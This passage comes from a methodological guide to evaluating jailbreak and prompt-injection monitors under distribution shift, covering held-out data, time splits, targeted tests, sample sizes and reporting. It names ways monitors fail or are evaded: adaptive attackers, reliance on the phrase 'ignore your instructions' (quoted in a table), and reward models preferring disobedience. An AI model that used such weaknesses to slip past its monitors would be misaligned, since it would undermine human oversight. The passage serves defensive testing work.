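The held-out data must not influence the choice of detector either. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares classifiers that judge the safety of language models' replies. It keeps two whole benchmarks out of training and uses them only after choosing the final classifiers. It runs 1,400 items from these benchmarks on four language models, with four attack techniques and two randomness settings, which gives 42,899 examples after excluding failed runs. However, the labels describe the original prompts, and nobody checked them against the replies. If a model safely refuses a harmful request, a classifier that correctly calls the reply safe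 could be marked wrong.

A team that needs shifted data to choose between versions should take it from a source that the final test doesn't use. The shop could compare versions on German messages and keep the Spanish ones for the final test.

The team can test on later periods by training on data up to a cutoff date and testing on data from after it. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) did this in *JailbreaksOverTime* with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

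The timeline is partly simulated. For many of the jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues drew each day's examples in proportion to users' votes on a website that collected jailbreaks, so the dates reflect popularity on that site rather than recorded attacks. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector, and attackers who do could make it fail much sooner.

Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a 0.1% false positive rate. The time gap between training and test data should therefore depend on how often the operator updates the detector. A nine-month gap will overstate the decline of a detector that is retrained weekly, and a one-week gap will greatly understate the decline of one that stays the same for a year. A short gap can also miss sudden changes. Piet and colleagues found that this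 kind of retraining works while jailbreaks change gradually but fails when a completely new kind appears.

Release dates can also mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a model's developer may have private access to material before its public release, so the model may have seen it before that date. Once testers publish their "later" examples, developers can train on them, and the test then needs newer data. Ming and colleagues report 15 new kinds of threat to Sangfor's product in two months. The figure is the company's own, but it suggests that yearly testing would be too infrequent for a service like that.

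### Criteria for a realistic shift

Researchers who study images and other data faced the problem of choosing shifts before language-model monitors became common. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, such as finding tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital or identifying animals in photographs from a new camera. They chose datasets by three criteria:

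- The shift causes a large drop in the performance of standard models.
- The split between training and test data, and the measure of success, reflect a real use, in the judgement of experts in the field.
- The problem looks solvable, because the training data come from several hospitals, cameras or other domains and record which example came from which.

WILDS includes only datasets where the shift causes a large drop in performance. That requirement suits a benchmark meant to encourage better methods, but an operator shouldn't use it to choose tests. Koh and colleagues left out several datasets with real shifts because performance held up, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places, so WILDS can't show how often real shifts reduce performance. If a shop's monitor works as well in Spanish as in English, the team should report that result and keep the test, since the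 next version of the monitor may not do as well.

The criterion of real use carries over best to detectors and monitors. Koh and colleagues assess the realism of the data, the task and the split separately. Images from the newest medical scanners are realistic data for a wealthy hospital but perhaps not for a small clinic. Training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photographs and testing it at night uses realistic photographs but an unrealistic split, because any sensible developer would train on both. Testing on hospitals missing from the training set is a realistic split, because collecting patients' data from every hospital is difficult.

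By this standard, the shop gains little from holding out German if it has plenty of German messages to train on. Holding out Polish is a realistic test if the shop will launch in Poland before it has any Polish messages.

### Natural and synthetic shifts

Koh and colleagues wanted realistic data partly because of earlier research on image recognition. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) called a shift natural if the test images were unmodified and synthetic if someone had altered existing images to test robustness, such as by adding blur or simulated fog. They used 204 models and 213 test conditions to study whether models that withstand synthetic shifts also withstand natural ones.

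A model that is more accurate on ordinary images is usually also more accurate on shifted ones, so they subtracted this expected benefit. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) the shifted accuracy typical of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. A model's effective robustness is then

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy usually reach 70% on the shifted test, a model that reaches 75% has an effective robustness of 5 points.

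Effective robustness on a freshly collected version of the standard test set correlated at only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial noise. Taori and colleagues concluded that synthetic tests at most weakly predict performance under natural shifts. However, models trained against adversarial noise had higher effective robustness to small changes between neighbouring video frames, and DeepAugment, which trains models on altered images, helped them recognise objects in paintings and sculptures.

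A more recent study, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), partly contradicts the division. It compared 26 methods in experiments with more than 100,000 models. Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with others, and simple alterations to the training images gave the best overall results on both synthetic and real-world datasets. But the researchers created many of the shifts by choosing which images to include, for example so that two attributes always occurred together in training, rather than by altering pixels. Both studies can therefore be right. They give the shop a reason to doubt that success with inserted typos will carry over to real messages, but neither tested text or AI monitors, so they can't be used to estimate how often it will.

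### Distant tests that a shortcut can pass

A test can be very different from the training data and still fail to reveal a shortcut. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) found this with reward models, classifiers that predict which of two replies better follows an instruction. Some of the paper's 69 shifts were meant only to be extreme, such as a change of subject, language or difficulty. Others tested for a specific mistake by making instruction-following conflict with something that usually accompanies it.

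Many of the extreme shifts caused little trouble. For example, a reward model based on Meta's LLaMA-30B and trained only on Python programming problems chose the better answer to 84% of questions about US history, where guessing would give 50%. This result alone does not show that the model had learned what following an instruction means.

The targeted tests contradicted that conclusion. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions preferred blatantly disobedient replies when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. They also preferred correct answers when the instruction asked for wrong ones. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the targeted ones. A developer who ran only the extreme tests would have seen only the improvement.

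Clymer and colleagues think that a preference for predictable text partly explains both results. Correct answers to history questions are usually more predictable, so a model with the wrong rule can still choose them. Across all the target data, the trained model agreed with the rule "pick the more predictable reply" 70% of the time, but picked the right reply only 66% of the time. The explanation remains uncertain because Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.2) between how well the rule fitted the training data and how closely the models followed it. The correlation should have been stronger if the models had learned the rule from those data.

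For the shop, the obvious look-alike is alarming language.

| | Contains "ignore your instructions" | Contains no such phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Attack from a public collection | File with a polite note asking the assistant to refund a different account |
| Harmless | Customer quotes a scam email and asks whether it is real | Ordinary question about a refund |

A monitor that only checks for the phrase classifies the public attack and the ordinary question correctly. Translating both into Polish would be a large shift, but the monitor would still pass if it had learned the phrase in several languages. The polite note and the quoted scam are much closer to the training data, yet they reveal that the monitor relies on the phrase.

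To find such cases, the team has to guess what its monitor might have learned by mistake. The present monitor's errors can suggest ideas, but a test built only from them distorts comparisons between monitors. Taori and colleagues saw this with ImageNet-A, a set of images that one model had misclassified. Among models more accurate than that one, each extra point on the standard test came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. Similarly, a set of attacks that the shop's present monitor missed would make almost any replacement look like a great improvement. The team should also sample attacks without regard to how the present monitor scored them.

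### Telling a hard test from a failure to transfer

A detector may score low on shifted data because of the shift itself or because the new data is harder for any detector. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that counts heads of wheat in photographs. If it was trained on European fields, it might do badly in North America because the fields look unfamiliar, or because the plants there grow closer together and are harder to count. They suggest training a second model on a mixture of old and new data and testing both models on the same new data. On the wheat dataset, the second model scored 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the first. Most of that gap must come from the missing training data, but the task is probably also hard, since the second model still made errors.

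GENIES similarly compares two accuracies on the target data: S, for a model trained only on the source data, and T, for a model tuned on examples like the target data. It calls T the target-tuned capability and reports the ratio S/T, which it calls elicitation. For the shift from Python to history, S/T was 87%, so T was about 97%. The other two rows in the table are invented.

| Test | S | T | S/T |
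|---|---|---|---|
| Python to US history | 84% | about 97% | 87% |
| Hard or badly labelled test | 60% | 62% | 97% |
| Failure to transfer | 60% | 95% | 63% |

The source-trained model has the same accuracy on both invented tests, but the team should respond to the two results differently. On the hard test, even a model trained for the task barely beats guessing, so the team should check the labels and whether the text contains enough information to decide. On the other test, only the source-trained model does badly, so better training data would probably help.

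The ratio can make a detector look better than it is, because it doesn't subtract what guessing would achieve. With two equally common classes, random guessing gives a ratio of 50% even when T is 100%. Reporting S and T separately avoids this problem.

T can also be too high to be a fair target. Tuning on the target data may give the model new capabilities instead of eliciting those it already has, so Clymer and colleagues used at most 650 examples. The model may also learn a shortcut from the target data. In their sycophancy tests, certain prompts revealed the right answer, so they tuned the comparison model on a version without those prompts. At the shop, the team could train a second monitor on half of the attacks from the sellers' portal and test both monitors on the other half, keeping variants of the same attack in the same half. Lie-detection researchers used the same kind of comparison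 to check for random label errors.

### Realistic and artificial tests together

The case for realistic shifts is that an operator needs to know how often the detector will be wrong in use, and this can only be measured on data from that use or something very like it. Taori and colleagues found only weak correlations between robustness to artificial shifts and robustness to natural ones, so an average over artificial changes, however many, is not a safe substitute.

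Real data have two drawbacks that collecting more won't remove. Messages from the sellers' portal differ from web chats in length, subject and style at once, so the team can't tell from a poor result what to fix. There are also no real data yet from the Polish launch, the next model version or attacks that haven't been invented. Clymer and colleagues compare artificial shifts to wind tunnels, in which engineers test aircraft parts before flight. Artificial shifts serve the same purpose but are less accurate, because engineers know a good deal about how air in a tunnel relates to air in flight, whereas nobody has a comparable theory for text.

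Artificial tests are also worth keeping because an attacker can deliberately send messages of a kind that never appears in ordinary traffic. Taori and colleagues likewise warn against using their results to argue for stopping research on adversarial examples, which they call a genuine security problem.

When the two kinds of test give different results, the team should use the realistic one to decide whether a detector is ready for its present users. A monitor that withstands every artificial edit but flags 3% of real sellers isn't ready. If a detector does well on real messages but fails an artificial test, the team should ask whether an attacker could easily create that condition or whether the company's own plans will create it. If so, the team should either fix the failure before launch or add a second safeguard.

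### A test plan for the shop

The team picks five axes that apply equally to harmless messages and attacks, so that every condition can shift both classes.

| Axis | Baseline | Other levels |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Web chat | Phone app, sellers' portal, email assistant |
| Language | English | German, Spanish, Polish |
| Length | 200 words | 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 words |
| Place of the text | Customer's message | Attached file, web page, order record |
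| Writing | Clean | Phone typos, heavy slang, machine translation |

Testing every combination of five axes with four levels each requires 4⁵ = 1,024 conditions. Changing one axis at a time requires 16, which are the baseline and the three other levels of each axis. At 3,000 harmless messages per condition, that is 48,000 messages instead of about 3.1 million.

Testing one change at a time can't reveal failures that need two changes together. The monitor might handle German messages and long English files but fail on long German files. An orthogonal array, a standard statistical design, selects 16 of the 1,024 combinations so that, for any two axes, every pair of levels occurs exactly once. If the baseline is one of the 16, each of the other 15 changes four axes at once. A poor result in one of these doesn't show which changes caused it, so the array complements the one-at-a-time tests. Running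 both takes 31 conditions, since they share the baseline.

Jeon and colleagues' results suggest that testing one shift at a time will still reveal much of the performance loss. In their image experiments, combined shifts were usually worse than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, it accounted for most of the loss. A team with a small budget could test the 16 single changes and then combine only the two or three that reduced performance most.

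The team also runs three tests outside these axes. It repeats the baseline with messages from the latest month. It reruns the whole plan when the shop changes its language model, which is especially important if the monitor is an activation probe. Finally, it gives a few skilled people time to adapt their attacks until they defeat the monitor.

### Sample sizes and what to report

Gao calculates that a detector that makes no errors on 3,000 independent examples has an error rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That limit rises to about 0.16% with one false alarm in 3,000 and 0.26% with three. A team that needs to show a rate below 0.1% should plan for a larger sample unless it expects no errors, because even a monitor with a true rate of 0.05% has only about a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 3,000 messages.

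The shop needs fewer attacks because it can tolerate more uncertainty about a miss rate of 10% than about a false positive rate of 0.1%. With 300 attacks per condition, a measured miss rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

The team sets the threshold on separate validation messages and records it before anyone scores the test data. If it later adjusts the threshold to improve a bad result, those test data have become validation data, and the new threshold needs a fresh sample. Four of the 16 conditions might give these invented results:

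| Condition | False alarms in 3,000 | 95% upper limit | Attacks missed in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.10% | 24 (8%) |
| German | 2 | 0.21% | 30 (10%) |
| Attached file | 3 | 0.26% | 69 (23%) |
| 20,000 words | 45 | 1.9% | 36 (12%) |

The false alarm rate is highest for long messages, and the rate of missed attacks is highest for attached files. If long messages make up 1% of traffic, their false alarms add only 0.015 percentage points to the overall rate. Sellers who send long case files would still notice them, and an attacker would care only about the attached files. The report should therefore give both error rates for every slice, the worst slice for each, and the traffic-weighted average. AUROC for each slice would help the team judge whether a new threshold could solve the problem.

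Average accuracy has hidden large failures. One WILDS dataset, used to test classifiers that detect abusive online comments, groups the comments by the demographic identities they mention. A standard model was 92.2% accurate on average but 56.0% accurate on the group where it did worst.

The result from the worst condition exaggerates how bad that condition is. If the monitor's true miss rate were 10% in all 16 conditions, testing 300 attacks in each would still give a worst measured rate of around 13% by chance. A fresh sample from that condition gives a fair estimate.

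Testing more slices also raises the chance that at least one limit is wrong. Each 95% limit can be wrong 5% of the time, so with 16 independent slices, that chance can reach 56%. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1% in all 16 slices at once, the team would need about 5,800 harmless messages in each slice and no false alarms.
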